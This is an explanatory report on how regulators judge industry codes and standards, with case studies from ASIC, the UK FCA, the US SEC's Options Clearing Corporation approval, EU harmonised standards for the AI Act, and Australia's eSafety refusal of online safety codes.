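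The general insurance code is the next large test of the guide. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Insurance industry opens consultation on new Code of Practice* (2026) lists legal enforceability among the new consumer protections. Libatique's *Insurers face legally binding Code obligations for first time under revised Code* (2026) reports that the version the industry submitted to ASIC is contractually enforceable. ASIC encourages this, although the Insurance Council was also responding to an independent review and a parliamentary inquiry into floods.

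ASIC is consulting until 23 December 2026 on whether to approve the General Insurance Code. The draft leaves out some commercial insurance, which is a key issue for brokers, according to *ASIC opens consultation on General Insurance Code before approval decision* (Recamara, 2026). ASIC's criterion against reducing benefits does not apply to this omission, because it covers only changes to codes that ASIC has already approved.

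### Recognition by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a lighter procedure, called recognition, for codes in markets outside its detailed rules. The idea came from a review by the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury in 2014 and 2015, after extensive misconduct in foreign exchange trading and in the setting of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The review found that earlier codes had been ineffective because they gave practitioners little guidance, were seldom updated, and had no effective way to ensure adherence.

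Most staff at firms covered by the FCA's conduct regime must "observe proper standards of market conduct", including in work that the FCA does not otherwise regulate. This duty is very general, and a code can spell out what it means in a particular market. FCA (2018) says that behaviour in line with a recognised code "will tend to indicate" compliance with the duty. Some respondents wanted the FCA to say that such behaviour would confirm compliance. The FCA refused because industry codes are sometimes high-level and seldom use legal language, and because it expects people to follow the spirit of the codes as well as the letter.

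Recognition still helps traders, because the FCA will usually not take action over behaviour it considers in line with a recognised code. Departing from the code is not in itself a breach, since there may be other proper ways to behave, but the FCA can use the code as evidence of what the proper standards were.

The FCA recognises a code only if it helps the FCA pursue its objectives and focuses on matters that binding rules do not already cover. The code must be free to use, and people other than its authors must have had a chance to criticise it. It must not condone practices the FCA has objected to. It should also aim to be clear, to cover the significant conduct issues a reader would expect, and to set standards that "knowledgeable, experienced and reasonable" people in the market would consider proper. Relying on the market's view of proper conduct is risky because people in a market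 can get used to bad habits. The word "reasonable" and the rule against condoning bad practices give the FCA some grounds to refuse a code that merely records those habits.

The FCA differs most from ASIC on enforcement. Some respondents suggested that codes should have independent monitoring and enforcement, but the FCA's final criteria do not require this. Nor do they require a code's writer to keep a list of who follows it, which is a statutory criterion in Australia. The FCA does not intend to supervise compliance with the codes directly, and expects firms to train and monitor their own staff.

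A code recognised by the FCA can reasonably lack its own means of enforcement, because it helps to interpret a duty that the FCA can already enforce against individuals. Many promises in an Australian code aren't backed by such a duty, so the code has to include its own means of enforcement.

The code's author first explains to the FCA how the code meets the criteria, and the FCA may ask for more information or a meeting. If the FCA sees a preliminary case for recognition, it consults the public on whether to recognise the code, but not on its content. It had planned to leave public consultation to the authors, but changed its mind after trade bodies and lawyers objected. It declined to publish a list of the codes it rejects, because it may turn down a good code that is not a priority.

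The FCA still runs the scheme and recognises codes for three years at a time. Its *Recognised industry codes* lists three codes recognised from 4 November 2025 to 3 November 2028: the FX Global Code for foreign exchange, the UK Money Markets Code and the Global Precious Metals Code. The FCA first recognised the FX and money markets codes in 2019 and recognised revised versions in 2021, according to the Bank of England's *FCA recognises the revised FX Global Code and UK Money Markets Code* (2025). The FCA has removed the Lending Standards Board's code from the list because the Board closed. The FCA always intended to recognise only a small number of codes, and the list remains short after eight years.

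### The SEC and rules written by self-regulatory organisations

In the United States, stock exchanges and the clearing agencies that settle trades between buyers and sellers write rules for the firms that use them. US law calls these bodies self-regulatory organisations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve a proposed rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, and must otherwise disapprove it. A clearing agency's rules must, among other things, protect investors and the public interest, and must not unfairly discriminate among participants or place an unnecessary burden on competition. Unlike the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which can weigh its evaluative criteria against each other, the SEC must find that a rule meets every requirement.

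In *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the amount of work behind such a finding. The case concerned the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), the only clearing agency for options listed on US exchanges. OCC had $25 million in capital reserves and decided it needed another $222 million at once, plus $117 million it could call on later. The five exchanges that owned OCC agreed to put up the money in return for dividends. OCC had previously refunded all its surplus fees to the firms that paid them, but under the plan about half of the surplus would go to the exchanges.

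The SEC approved the plan in 2016. Two exchanges that did not own shares in OCC challenged the approval, along with a clearing firm and the trading company Susquehanna.

A central question was whether the dividends were reasonable or a windfall for the owners. In its order, the SEC said only that OCC's board had found them reasonable with the help of independent outside experts. The SEC apparently did not know who the experts were and had not seen their work. At the hearing, its lawyer stopped relying on the experts and argued that the SEC could trust the board's decision-making process. The court did not accept that argument.

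The court then looked at how the plan had been adopted. The exchanges due to receive the dividends had seats on the board and an effective veto over certain proposals, while the exchanges that owned no shares had no seats. Only four of the nine directors who represented clearing firms had voted for the plan. In any case, the judges said, a regulator cannot rely on an applicant's process without examining the proposal itself, because it would then approve nearly anything.

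The court found similar faults elsewhere in the order. The SEC accepted OCC's figure for the capital it needed because OCC said it had used a "methodical and reasoned approach". The SEC also relied on the fall in upfront fees without counting the loss of year-end refunds, and it misdescribed one part of the plan. Under the plan, if the owners had to supply the backup capital and OCC did not repay it within 24 months, refunds would end for good but dividends could resume. The order said at one point that both would end.

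The judges sent the case back because the SEC should have "critically reviewed OCC's analysis or performed its own". They did not decide whether the plan broke the law. They left the approval in force because the SEC might approve the plan again, and OCC could unwind it later if necessary.

A regulator can still use an applicant's evidence. Technical rules would be hard to assess without it, and the SEC could have adopted OCC's analysis after testing it. The table that ASIC requests from applicants carries the same risk as OCC's filing, because the applicant writes it to win approval. The American decision does not bind ASIC, but an assessor who copied such a table into a decision without testing it would repeat the SEC's mistake.

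When the SEC reviewed the plan again, it asked for more material. OCC sent a consultant's report on the dividends, and its opponents sent a professor's rebuttal. In SEC (2019), the Commission disapproved the plan it had once approved because it lacked the information to tell whether the dividends were reasonable or whether the plan had burdened competition. It did not find that the plan was harmful. The Commission's rules put the burden of proof on the organisation that proposes a rule, so in a case like this missing evidence decides the outcome against the applicant.

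The SEC also examined whether OCC had followed its own by-laws, which required it to tell the other exchanges promptly about matters that its executive chairman considered competitively significant. OCC argued that the chairman had to share information only if he had decided it was significant. The SEC replied that he could then avoid the duty by never considering the question. The SEC had approved the by-law in 2002 because OCC had said it would secure fair representation for those exchanges, and the SEC rejected a reading that would remove that protection.

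The law firm Davis Polk, which advises financial companies, predicted in *D.C. Circuit Raises the Bar on SEC Review of SRO Rule Filings* (2017) that the judgment could materially slow approvals and encourage more challenges on procedural grounds. Approving the OCC plan without checking it had drawbacks too. The plan stayed in effect for almost four years, and OCC announced about $75 million in dividends under it for 2015 to 2017 alone.

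## How does the European Commission decide whether to cite a harmonised standard?

When a European standards organisation finishes a harmonised standard, the European Commission must decide whether to cite it, which means publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates the presumption of conformity, and the Commission notes that it is then up to public authorities to disprove conformity. Regulation 1025/2012 governs the procedure.

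### The request, the draft and the annex

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements", for example that a machine must not injure its operator, and have left the technical details to standards. Under Article 10 of the Regulation, the Commission first sends a request to one or more of three standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC (which covers electrical products) and ETSI (which covers telecommunications). They are private bodies and may decline. The request sets out what the standard must cover, and the Commission later checks the finished standard against both the request and the law.

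A technical committee of experts then writes the text, using "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. Commission officials can attend as observers but do not draft or vote. Anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body during a public enquiry, and then the national bodies hold a formal vote.

Each harmonised standard has an annex that maps legal requirements to its clauses. A law might require that electric heaters not give shocks, not start fires and carry a warning in the buyer's language. If the annex matches clauses to shocks and fires but not to warnings, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to meet only the first two requirements. It has to show in some other way that its warnings comply.

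This annex is close to a ready-made gap analysis. It starts from the law, whereas the EU Cloud Code's controls catalogue starts from the code, so it is easier to see what the text leaves out. But the drafters fill in the annex themselves and may list a clause against a requirement that it only partly meets, so an assessor has to test each match, just as the SEC should have tested the clearing agency's figures.

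### What the Commission checks

CEN-CENELEC's *The functioning of the HAS system, interactions with HAS consultants* (2023), slides from a webinar with the Commission, describes three steps in the Commission's own check. Officials first check formalities, such as whether a request exists, whether the annex is included and whether anyone has lodged a formal objection. They then check that the parts of the standard supporting the law are clear, and that the standard contains no requirements outside the scope of the request. Finally, they assess whether the standard "sufficiently satisfies" the legal requirements it aims to cover.

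It is unclear how far this last step lets the Commission question the engineers' technical choices. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission wrote that it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". In the same reply, it committed to assessing whether AI standards offer "a guaranteed level of protection". These statements are hard to reconcile because the level of protection depends on technical content, such as the width of the gap in a lawnmower's blade guard. In practice, the Commission seems able to refuse to cite a standard that allows too wide a gap, but not to write in a narrower one.

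The Commission can cite a standard in full, cite it with restrictions or decline to cite it. A restriction lets it accept most of a standard without endorsing a weak part. In January 2025, it cited EN 18031, a series of cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment, with several restrictions. The standards allowed devices to let users go without a password. The Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from any device that used this option, so its maker must have it assessed by an independent body.

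Article 11 of the Regulation allows a member state or the European Parliament to object formally if it believes that a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it must decide whether to keep the reference, keep it with a restriction or withdraw it. Companies and consumer groups cannot lodge a formal objection themselves. They can comment during the public enquiry, but after that they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

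### The HAS consultants

For most product laws, the Commission gets outside help with the assessment. It pays the professional services firm EY to manage a pool of harmonised standards (HAS) consultants, whom EY selects and hires. The Commission considers the consultants' reports but does not have to follow them.

A HAS consultant has five things to check:

- whether the document qualifies as a harmonised standard at all
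- which legal requirements it is meant to cover
- whether it sufficiently satisfies them
- whether its scope goes beyond the request and the law
- whether any extra material wrongly appears to have legal backing.

The consultants report several times while a standard is in development. According to CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* of March 2024, they must first assess a "mature draft" that is technically ready for public enquiry. They report again at the enquiry and before the formal vote. If the report before the vote is negative, the committee can revise the draft and ask for one more report. Each report normally takes five weeks. The Commission can also ask the consultants to verify a finished standard before deciding whether to cite it.

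| Outcome of the report | When it applies | What follows if the Commission agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The consultant finds no obstacle | The Commission can normally cite the standard without a restriction |
| Conditional compliance | The only problem is the dates of references to linked standards that are still in draft | The same, once the standards organisation has fixed the references |
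| Lack of compliance | Any other problem | Citation is unlikely unless the text changes, though a restriction is sometimes possible |

"Conditional compliance" is much narrower than it sounds. A consultant who finds a draft acceptable except for one weak safety test has to report a lack of compliance instead.

### How often drafts fail

The current contract took effect on 1 August 2022 and raised the consultants' budget from 2,200 to 3,400 working days a year. EY completed no reports in the first three months, so all 242 requests for assessment from August 2022 waited at least two months for a report that should take five weeks. By early 2023 EY was completing slightly more requests than it received. By 5 May 2023, it had accepted 695 requests and completed 355 reports.

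Spread evenly over the year, the budget of 3,400 days comes to a bit less than four days for each of those 695 requests, including the time consultants spend in meetings. Some standards are short and some requests concern a revised draft, but four days is not long to judge whether a complicated safety standard satisfies a law.

Most of the reports were negative. The average compliance rate was 19% across all sectors and 30% for radio equipment, and no toy standard passed. These figures cover drafts at every stage, so they don't measure how often the Commission refuses finished standards. One purpose of an early report is to find faults while the committee can still correct them.

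A negative report doesn't necessarily mean the product would be dangerous, either. References to other standards are an important cause of failure. Suppose a cited heater standard tells manufacturers to test cables according to a cable standard, without specifying which edition. When another committee revises the cable standard, the heater standard's requirements change too, even though the Commission has never assessed the new version. According to the webinar slides, there is "zero tolerance" for undated references in clauses that support essential requirements, apart from a few accepted cases such as standard graphical symbols.

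A negative report does not stop voting at the public enquiry, but CENELEC suspends the process if the report comes before the formal vote. If the committee can resolve the issues within seven weeks, the vote can start without another report from the consultants. Otherwise, the committee can request the extra assessment or, in exceptional cases, meet the consultants and the Commission together.

If none of this works, CENELEC can abandon the standard, or it can remove the annex and every other link to the law and publish the text as an ordinary European standard. Following that standard gives no presumption of conformity. A buyer can't tell from the "EN" and number on the cover whether the Commission has accepted a standard, and has to look in the Official Journal.

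### Complaints about the system

The consultants may clarify their comments, but they may not advise a committee on how to make its standard compliant. This is sensible, since a consultant who had suggested the wording would later be assessing their own work. Still, it must be frustrating for a committee to learn that a clause has failed and get no help with rewriting it.

CENELEC's rules for challenging an assessment suggest what committees and consultants argue about. A committee may object that the consultant relied on an interpretation of guidance nobody had agreed, or read an essential requirement in a debatable way. It may also object that the consultant interfered in the drafting, made scientific comments beyond the scope of the task, or ignored an arrangement the Commission had accepted for that sector. EY has three weeks to answer. If the same kind of challenge recurs, CENELEC looks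 for a more general solution.

The Commission addressed some of these concerns in the 2022 contract. Under the previous contract, consultants could only pass or fail a draft. The Commission added conditional compliance so that a draft would not fail just because other standards linked to it were unfinished. It also gave committees the right to a further assessment after a negative report at the last stage, and raised the maximum share of time that consultants may spend on communication from 20% to 25%, but it kept the ban on drafting advice.

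ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants the Commission to replace the consultants with a permanent in-house assessment team of experts from several disciplines, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC also warns against speeding up procedures at the expense of inclusiveness. Orgalim, which represents manufacturers, has asked for smoother handling of formal objections and no penalties for delays in drafting.

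The Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market, according to KAN, a German body that works on workplace safety standards. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace Regulation 1025/2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to software among the reasons for the change.

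The proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests, and let interim documents support conformity until the full standard is finished. It would also clarify when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications", which are technical rules it adopts itself. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that these measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

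Four years is still a long time in AI. The consultants can't be responsible for most of the six years, because they report at most four times on a standard and normally take five weeks each time. Repeated redrafting after negative reports presumably adds more time, but faster assessment alone would not solve the problem.

### Assessing AI standards in-house

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission sent them a first request for standards in 2023, before the Act was adopted, and an amended one in 2025. The Commission lists ten areas for the standards to cover: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

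The Commission decided that its own officials, rather than the HAS consultants, would assess these standards. The officials use the consultants' checklist, which the Commission agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should fit EU law without reinterpreting it or repeating it unsuitably, and should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible. Data protection authorities similarly insist that a code be concrete and testable.

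Another criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This makes sense for a heater but is an odd fit for a standard on quality management, which is largely about how a company organises itself. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman does not explain how officials would apply the criterion to such a standard.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against the checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission considers such early involvement an advantage over the old arrangement, in which quality problems were often found only when a standard was being considered for citation.

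That seems right, but it means the Commission is judging work it helped to shape, as it did with the general-purpose AI code. Its officials sit in on JTC 21's meetings, help the committee's experts understand the Act, comment on drafts and then assess the final text, whereas HAS consultants have to stay out of the drafting.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI published in 2023, could meet the AI Act's Article 17 requirement for a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable because its concept of risk was fundamentally different from the Act's and it set different objectives for the management system.

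An assessor who compares the texts clause by clause can easily miss the difference over risk unless they also compare definitions. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, which might include entering a market on time. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Both texts can tell a company to "identify and treat risks", but the company could end up with two quite different lists depending on which definition it used. This was a judgement about an existing international standard, not the rejection of a text that JTC 21 had written for the Act.

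### EN 18286

JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, whose title specifies that it is for "EU AI Act regulatory purposes". The first substantive clauses of CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286*, deal with identifying the regulatory requirements that apply to a company and determining the scope of its quality management system. The law firm CMS explains that Annex ZA maps the standard to Article 17, and that a provider must meet the "shall" clauses to get the presumption of conformity.

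In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay in the work and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It said it did not plan to write common specifications at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

It didn't need to do so for EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission cited it on 14 October, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The final stage, from adoption to citation, took three months. The early review of drafts may have shortened it, though one standard is too few to tell.

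CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, control over an AI system's life cycle, documentation and consistency in development. The standard applies to providers in any sector. The announcement's claim that it "changes everything" is somewhat exaggerated, since the standard covers only one of ten areas.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow EN 18286 to gain the presumption that its quality management system meets Article 17, to the extent that Annex ZA covers that article. The company still has to show that its training data are good enough, that the rankings are accurate, that the software is secure and that a recruiter can overrule it. The other standards cover those requirements.

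Risk management is the most important example. Article 17 requires a quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. An auditor who applies EN 18286 can therefore check that the company has such a system and keeps records of it. But a company can have excellent, fully documented procedures and still set the wrong threshold for unacceptable risk. The separate standard on risk management covers whether the system would catch a serious risk to applicants.

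EN 18286 also does nothing for the providers of general-purpose models, because the Commission's request covered only high-risk systems.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

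The Commission's answers show how little it knows about who writes the texts it assesses. It has no official statistics on how many members of JTC 21 come from industry. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

The Commission cited a survey by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the claim that industry dominates, but a headcount does not measure influence, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

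There is also some evidence that smaller interests have a say. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the quality management and risk management standards. The trade unions' representative leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps to pay for such participation across all fields of standardisation. ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU.

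The complaint proposed that the Commission apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but a much weaker one to disclosing them, since an engineer can say who employs her and keep drafting. The Commission's only reply on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its impact on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

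It also argued that the public's right to see cited standards, which the EU's Court of Justice has recognised, does not extend to drafts or the minutes of meetings, because a draft standard has no legal effect. Outsiders therefore have their strongest claim to see a text only after the Commission has decided to cite it. Before that, they depend mainly on the public enquiry, where they can read the draft but not find out who argued for which clause.

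In a May letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thanked the Commission for its constructive engagement and its detailed response of 12 February. She evidently still saw a problem. On 27 November 2026, six weeks after the Commission cited EN 18286, she asked it to improve transparency around the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request concerns the conduct of the standards organisations, whose rules of procedure the Commission had called "internal matters".

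The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, but the Commission has its own reasons to want the information. If it knew that most of the people who drafted a clause on accuracy testing worked for companies that would have to pass the test, it could read that clause more carefully.

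## How does a regulator find the gaps in a code?

A harmonised standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the law. Most industry codes have no such annex, so the regulator has to match the clauses itself. Australia's eSafety is a good example because, unlike the authorities that approved the EU Cloud Code, it published the changes it asked for.

### The four steps

A regulator can carry out a gap analysis as follows:

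1. Break the duty into separate requirements, each narrow enough to compare with a clause.
2. For each requirement, list every provision of the code that bears on it. An empty list is already a finding.
3. Test each provision. Does it cover every firm, user and harm that the requirement covers? Is it specific enough that two readers would agree on what a firm must do? Does it bind firms or only encourage them? Could an outsider check whether a firm had complied?
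4. Decide whether the remaining shortfalls are serious enough to refuse the code.

eSafety doesn't describe its method this way, but its letters to industry follow roughly the same order.

Breaking the duty into a list of requirements needs the most care, because any requirement missing from the list is left out of the rest of the analysis. The Online Safety Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) lets eSafety register a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards" for the matters of substantial relevance to the community that it deals with. That phrase is too general to compare with a code line by line, so when eSafety asked six trade associations for codes in April 2022, it gave them a numbered list of matters to deal with. Under Matter 1, firms should have effective ways to detect and prevent the spread and storage of the worst illegal material, and under Matter 11,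 they should publish annual reports.

The list also stops an association from passing the Act's test by leaving out difficult matters, which it could otherwise do because the test applies only to matters that a code deals with. If eSafety specifies a matter in its request and the draft lacks appropriate safeguards for it, eSafety has grounds to write a binding standard instead.

Matching provisions to requirements is mostly clerical work. One of the drafts covered "designated internet services" (DIS), a broad legal category that includes most websites and apps as well as file storage. The DIS draft had eight measures for Matter 1, two for Matter 4 (limiting the hosting of illegal material in Australia) and one optional measure for Matter 5 (cooperation between firms), according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023).

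To test those measures, a regulator needs to know the industry as well as the code's text. eSafety looked at what firms already did, what technology was available to them, and whether it could enforce each commitment. For messaging services, the parallel *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023) also lists international approaches and reports by governments and charities among the evidence eSafety considered.

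The last step has no formula. Some faults are trivial, such as a wrong cross-reference in the messaging draft. eSafety's refusals suggest that a fault is serious if the harm is grave, firms could reasonably prevent it, and nothing else in the code makes up for the missing protection.

### Kinds of gap

The simplest gap is the omission of something the duty requires. The DIS draft told firms to assess their own risk but did not list the age of their actual users as a factor. eSafety objected that a service with many child users and a chat function has a relatively high risk of grooming.

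A provision can also be too narrow. The drafts applied to "Australian end-users", which they defined as people ordinarily resident in Australia, whereas the Act covers anyone who uses the service in Australia. A Danish tourist in Sydney would have been outside the codes. A footnote in the eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the search engine code shows that the associations later kept the phrase but changed its definition. The gap in the messaging draft was more harmful, because among services in its highest risk tier, only the "very large" ones had to detect known child abuse material.

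A code gives a firm too much discretion when it lets the firm decide how much of the code applies to it. The DIS draft sorted services into three tiers using a list of risk factors, but it did not specify how to weight them. A firm could have stressed the factors that favoured it and put itself in a low tier, and eSafety would have found it hard to prove the firm wrong. In the version eSafety eventually refused, services in the lowest tier had no duties unless they added a significant new feature that raised their risk.

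A similar problem arose from a clause in the terms shared by all the codes, which said that no code could require a firm to make encryption "or other information security measures less effective". eSafety thought the words about other security measures made the exception very easy to claim and could excuse firms from many of their commitments.

A code can also require a policy without requiring anyone to apply it. The DIS draft required firms to have processes that would enable them to act when users broke the rules. A firm could publish its rules, keep them up to date, never act on them and still comply. Inman Grant (2023), the eSafety Commissioner, found a similar gap in the search engine draft, which included a commitment to "ongoing investments" in algorithms. To comply, a firm only had to explain how it indexed web pages and test its algorithms regularly. The firm did not have to change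 the algorithm if the tests showed that abuse material was easy to find.

An assessor can find many of these gaps by imagining a firm that does only what the code's wording requires and asking what could still go wrong.

### The refusal of 31 May 2023

The associations had until 9 September 2022 to submit their codes, and eSafety extended this to 18 November. On 9 February 2023 it sent them its preliminary views. None of the eight drafts met the Act's requirements at that point, according to InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns*. These were the main faults in the DIS draft:

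| Matter | What the draft provided | Fault | Change requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and prevent the worst illegal material | No duty on file storage services to detect known child abuse material | Omission | Storage services must detect and remove it |
| 2. Detect and prevent other illegal violent and drug-related material | Processes that enable firms to enforce their policies | No duty to apply the policies | Firms must enforce them |
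| 4. Limit the hosting of illegal material in Australia | Policies and terms of use | The faults under Matters 1 and 2 | The same changes |
| 5. Cooperate with other firms | An optional measure | Not mandatory | Mandatory for storage services |
| 11. Report each year | Six months to answer a request for a report | Too slow for eSafety to check compliance | Two months |

Other clauses delayed the first reports beyond the six months in the last row. eSafety calculated that it would receive no reports until at least 18 months after registration.

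The associations submitted a revised code on 31 March. eSafety refused it on 31 May, almost 14 months after the original notice. The eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the DIS code lists failures on Matters 1, 2 and 4 only, so the associations had evidently done enough on cooperation and reporting.

Three faults remained. File storage services had no duty to detect known child abuse or pro-terror material. They had no duty to invest in ways to disrupt and deter such material, including new material that nobody had yet identified. They also did not have to enforce their own policies if they considered themselves unable to review the material users reported.

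eSafety accepted that some services cannot see what their users store. But it expected firms to judge their abilities by the way they had already built their services, and to make no effort to change the design. A firm that can't open a file can still make enquiries or send its owner a warning.

All three faults counted against Matters 1 and 4, while Matter 2 failed only because of the policies. Because one missing duty can cause a code to fail several matters, the number of failed matters is a poor guide to how bad the code is.

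### The argument over file storage

"Known" material is material that a specialist organisation has already verified. The organisation converts each image or video into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. A storage company can calculate hashes for its users' files and compare them with the organisation's list. A match indicates a copy of a verified file, and nobody has to look through the user's other photographs. Matching can't find new material, which is why eSafety also wanted companies to invest in other tools.

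The associations replied that they could not agree "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". People expect their stored photographs to be private, and a company that checks every file for one purpose could later check for others.

eSafety answered that hash matching protects privacy because it does not review the content of files and carries a minimal risk of false matches. It added that the children in the images have privacy too, which offenders violate again each time they share a file. On practicality, it noted that more than 200 organisations used one such tool, PhotoDNA, and that some of the main storage companies already scanned for known material.

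eSafety used outside evidence to show that storage services were part of the problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, had reported that offenders misused image hosts and online storage more often than other types of website. eSafety also cited the OECD, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the WeProtect Global Alliance and the Australian Institute of Criminology.

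Another comparison was with voluntary principles on child abuse material that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Dropbox had endorsed, which went further than the draft code. The principles were a good benchmark because a company can't easily call a measure unreasonable after endorsing it in public. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, since companies may accept a voluntary principle because nobody can enforce it.

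The evidence supports the two points eSafety most needed to establish, that offenders used storage services and that many companies could detect known material. It does not show how much abuse a new duty would prevent, and eSafety recognised that offenders may move to smaller platforms when larger ones act. But Matter 1 called for "reasonable and proactive steps", and eSafety did not need to predict the size of the benefit to find that a code without this step fell short.

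Its answer on privacy was less complete for services with end-to-end encryption, where the company cannot read the files it stores. eSafety had to deal with those services when it wrote its own rules.

### What happens when a code fails

The European Commission can approve a harmonised standard with restrictions, but eSafety cannot do this with a code. If a code fails the test on one matter, eSafety has no power to register it. eSafety therefore had to reject the DIS code's good measures, including a duty on the highest-risk websites to detect known abuse material, along with the rest of the code.

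eSafety can then write a binding industry standard. It can also do so if:

- the associations ignore its request or miss the progress targets in it
- no association represents the sector, and none comes into existence after eSafety publishes a notice
- a code has been on the register for at least 180 days, is not working adequately, and its authors have failed to fix it after a written request.

eSafety must consider a standard necessary or convenient, and must give the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft. If a registered code conflicts with a standard, the standard prevails.

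Five of the eight codes passed in May 2023, covering social media, app stores, internet providers, hosting companies and equipment. eSafety was due to register them on 16 June, according to the Communications Alliance (2023), which helped write them. The eSafety Commissioner's *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards* explains that the social media code requires higher-risk services to use technology to detect and remove known child abuse and pro-terror images. The DIS code did not impose this kind of duty on storage services.

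eSafety refused the messaging code as well as the DIS code. The messaging code did not require email services and some partially encrypted messaging services to detect known child abuse material. Inman Grant called these basic requirements "non-negotiable".

The regulator published draft standards for both sectors in November 2023 and registered the final versions in June 2024. They came into force that December, a year after the five codes. The delay was a drawback of refusing the codes, although the refused DIS code would not have made storage companies look for abuse material at all.

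The DIS standard requires storage services to detect and remove known child abuse material, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet* (2024) on its registration. A second *Fact sheet* (2024) lists several concessions that eSafety made after consulting on the draft. A provider doesn't have to use a detection method if the method would weaken end-to-end encryption or create a systemic vulnerability, or if it isn't "reasonably practicable". The provider can consider cost when deciding what is practicable, but must weigh it against the severity of the harm. Storage services have to look for known pro-terror material only where they suspect a user of storing it and several people have used the account. In its letter of February 2023, eSafety had asked for a commitment to detect such material without those conditions.

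These concessions suggest that the industry's objections had some merit. They are still narrower than the gap in the refused code, because a provider that relies on one of the exceptions must take appropriate alternative action. eSafety can also require the provider to describe and justify what it did, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content*.

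eSafety also used the standard to cover services that the refused code had not singled out. Apps that let users generate images, without enough controls to prevent extreme material, must stop people from using them to produce child abuse material. Platforms that distribute AI models made by other people must ban such use and enforce the ban. eSafety was more cautious about companies that supply models to other businesses. It put them in the lowest tier while it waited to see how the industry and wider AI regulation would develop.

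### A gap that opened after the draft

eSafety neither registered nor refused the search engine code in May 2023. Companies had recently announced that they were building generative AI into search, and the code did not deal with the risks. A search engine that only lists web pages can lead a user to abuse material, but one with an image generator might create it.

The February letter about this code objected to the commitment on algorithms, the reporting rules and the definition of users, but did not mention generative AI. The associations could fairly have complained that eSafety added a demand after they had responded to its comments. But eSafety had to be satisfied with the code's safeguards when it made the decision, and by then search engines were changing.

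eSafety asked for a revised code within four weeks. The associations sent one on 6 July and another, after more comments, on 14 August. eSafety registered the code on 8 September. The code now covers any search function that uses AI. Search companies must take appropriate steps to keep child abuse material out of AI-generated answers, reduce the risks from synthetic material, and make clear when a user is interacting with AI.

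They must also review the risks before they introduce a feature that significantly increases them. This is probably the most useful addition in the long term because it doesn't depend on the authors guessing what the next feature will be.

### The codes of 2025

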